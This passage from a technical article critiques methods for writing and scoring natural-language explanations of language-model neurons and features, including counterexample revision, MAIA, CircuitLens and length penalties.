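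The GPT-4 results may also reflect a selection effect. The original prompt ranked first on neurons chosen because their published explanations had scored above 0.35, but only fourth on randomly chosen neurons. The paper attributes this to the choice of neurons, since GPT-4 wrote the published explanations using the original prompt. The differences are about the size of the margin of error, but the concern is reasonable because testing a method on neurons where it has already scored well gives it an advantage.

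Agreement between human ratings and the score about prompts doesn't show that they would agree about two explanations of the same neuron. In the paper's example, all five explanations are about shops and retail and differ only slightly in wording. Ratings of such explanations can't show whether people would choose "the word *stop*" over a version that mentions the negation.

People who see the same texts may also overrate explanations that name only the highest-activating token. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues criticise crowdsourced evaluations for typically using only the highest-activating inputs.

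One commenter on Neuronpedia objected that "Historical" was too broad for a direction that activates on Greek and Persian figures. Another noticed that a supposed sports neuron also fired, more weakly, on texts about other subjects, and that all of the texts seemed to contain numbers. This commenter suggested that the neuron might respond to words around numbers, but the next commenter disagreed. These readers found possible errors by looking at the activations, but their comments don't establish how often the worse explanation gets the higher score.

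### Revising an explanation against counterexamples

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples to an explanation, measured the neuron's activations on them, and then had GPT-4 revise the explanation. For "the word *stop*", GPT-4 might suggest "Please stop the car". If the neuron did not activate on that sentence but did activate on "Don't stop the car", GPT-4 could add the negation to the explanation. This gives GPT-4 examples where the neuron is inactive, which the top-activating texts lack.

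Bills and colleagues report that revision raised scores, but this doesn't show that revision fixed explanations that name only the highest-activating token. If "the word *stop*" already scores 1 on the test texts, adding the negation can't raise its score. Any average improvement must come from neurons whose original explanations scored below 1. A developer who keeps revisions only when the score rises would discard the correct revision.

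The counterexamples can also be incomplete. EleutherAI noted that a language model might write sentences with "don't stop" but none with "won't stop". If the explainer gets only the "don't stop" sentences, it may revise "the word *stop*" to "*stop* after *don't*", which is too narrow and can score lower than the original.

Finding a meaning that the explanation omits is harder still. If a neuron fires on "stop" and more weakly on Roman numerals, a model given an explanation that mentions only "stop" is unlikely to test a Roman numeral. Texts from a large collection that weakly activate the neuron would be more useful than invented counterexamples.

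Ma and colleagues combine their search for close negative sentences with explanations made of separate components. Their explainer repeatedly refines these explanations, following a tree of possible revisions. They report that both the structured format and the tree-based explainer improve explanation quality. Separate components should also make it easier to state a condition or add a second meaning without rewriting the whole explanation.

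MAIA, a system for explaining vision neurons, goes further by planning its own experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe how it proposes images, examines the resulting activations and uses them to choose the next test. It can create or edit images, so it can change an object's surroundings while leaving the object in place, just as changing "don't stop" to "must stop" changes the context but keeps the word "stop". On artificial neurons with known functions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of MILAN, which writes its explanations in a single step, but only slightly preferred them to explanations written by people.

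### Tracing the context that triggers a feature

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) look inside the network to find which words in a text caused a feature to fire. They use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations.

One of their two methods, WeightLens, uses the network's weights to find tokens that should activate a feature, then runs each token through the network and keeps only those that activate the feature on their own. For a feature that responds to "don't stop", the token "stop" would fail this check. WeightLens found at least one valid token description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. For many of these features, a token-only explanation may be right. The other features may depend on context, though the search could also have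 missed some of their tokens.

CircuitLens, the other method, is for features that depend on context:

1. It samples 100 activating texts from the feature's whole range. It divides the activations into 20 bins by strength and draws more heavily from the rare ones. A bin with 1,000 times as many activations as another supplies only about twice as many examples.
2. For each text, it calculates how much every earlier token contributed to the activation, and hides the tokens that contributed little.
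3. It can also have the model continue the text, then identify which of the new words the feature influenced.
4. It groups texts in which the same parts of the network activated the feature.
5. A language model describes each group separately and then combines the descriptions.

The second step relies on attention heads. The contribution of token $s$ to a feature at token $t$, through one head, is

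$$A_{ts}\,\bigl(W^{\top}\mathbf{f}\bigr)\cdot\mathbf{r}_s .$$

Here $A_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight from $t$ to $s$, $\mathbf{r}_s$ is the network's internal vector at $s$, $W$ is the matrix the head applies to that vector, and $\mathbf{f}$ is the direction the feature responds to. If a head carries information from "don't" to "stop" and this helps the feature fire, "don't" has a large contribution. The explainer would then receive little more than "don't stop", with "stop" marked as the most active token. The formula counts only each head's direct contribution, so it may miss context that reaches the feature through other layers.

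The active tokens of one feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B have no clear pattern, but its contributing tokens do. The feature fires on things that the text has already mentioned or has marked with words such as "the", "this" or "former". Another feature, in layer 21, fires on "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to help the model produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". An explanation that named only the word "on" would leave out that effect.

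Golimblevskaia and colleagues evaluated the explanations with Puri and colleagues' measures instead of simulation. Extremely low clarity was far less common among CircuitLens explanations than among those based on activations alone. This is some evidence that the traced context made the explanations more precise.

The best results came from showing the explainer top-activating texts from a collection of 2.3 billion tokens. Texts from the whole range of activations, drawn from only 24 million tokens, gave competitive results and sometimes beat the older methods. The size of the collection and the choice of texts changed together, so their effects are hard to separate, and the experiment doesn't settle which examples to show the explainer.

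### Short explanations and incomplete ones

Paulo and colleagues believe that shorter explanations are generally more useful, and they plan to take length into account in future scores. People can read and compare short explanations more easily, and a long list of examples may hide the pattern behind them. They already instruct the explainer to keep explanations short and not to list several possible interpretations. The second instruction might make the explainer less likely to name both meanings when a feature has two unrelated ones.

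A short explanation can still include a condition. Gao and colleagues' neuron fires on *stop* after both "don't" and "can't", and "*stop* after a negation" covers both cases in four words, one more than "the word *stop*". A list of the activating phrases would be much longer and might still be incomplete.

Length is also a poor guide to coverage. Paulo and colleagues describe explanations from top examples as more concise, but the two pairs they print don't follow this pattern. The narrower buffer explanation has 32 words and the broader one 29. For the food feature, the useful explanation has 38 words and the vague one 22.

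A penalty for length could make a faulty score worse. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.01 per word, and both explanations of the "don't stop" neuron score 1 on the usual test texts. "The word *stop*" gets 0.97 and "*stop* after a negation" gets 0.96, so the penalty turns a tie into a wrong ranking. If half of the texts that don't activate the neuron in a detection test contain "stop", the token-only explanation gets 0.72 after the same penalty and the complete one gets 0.96.
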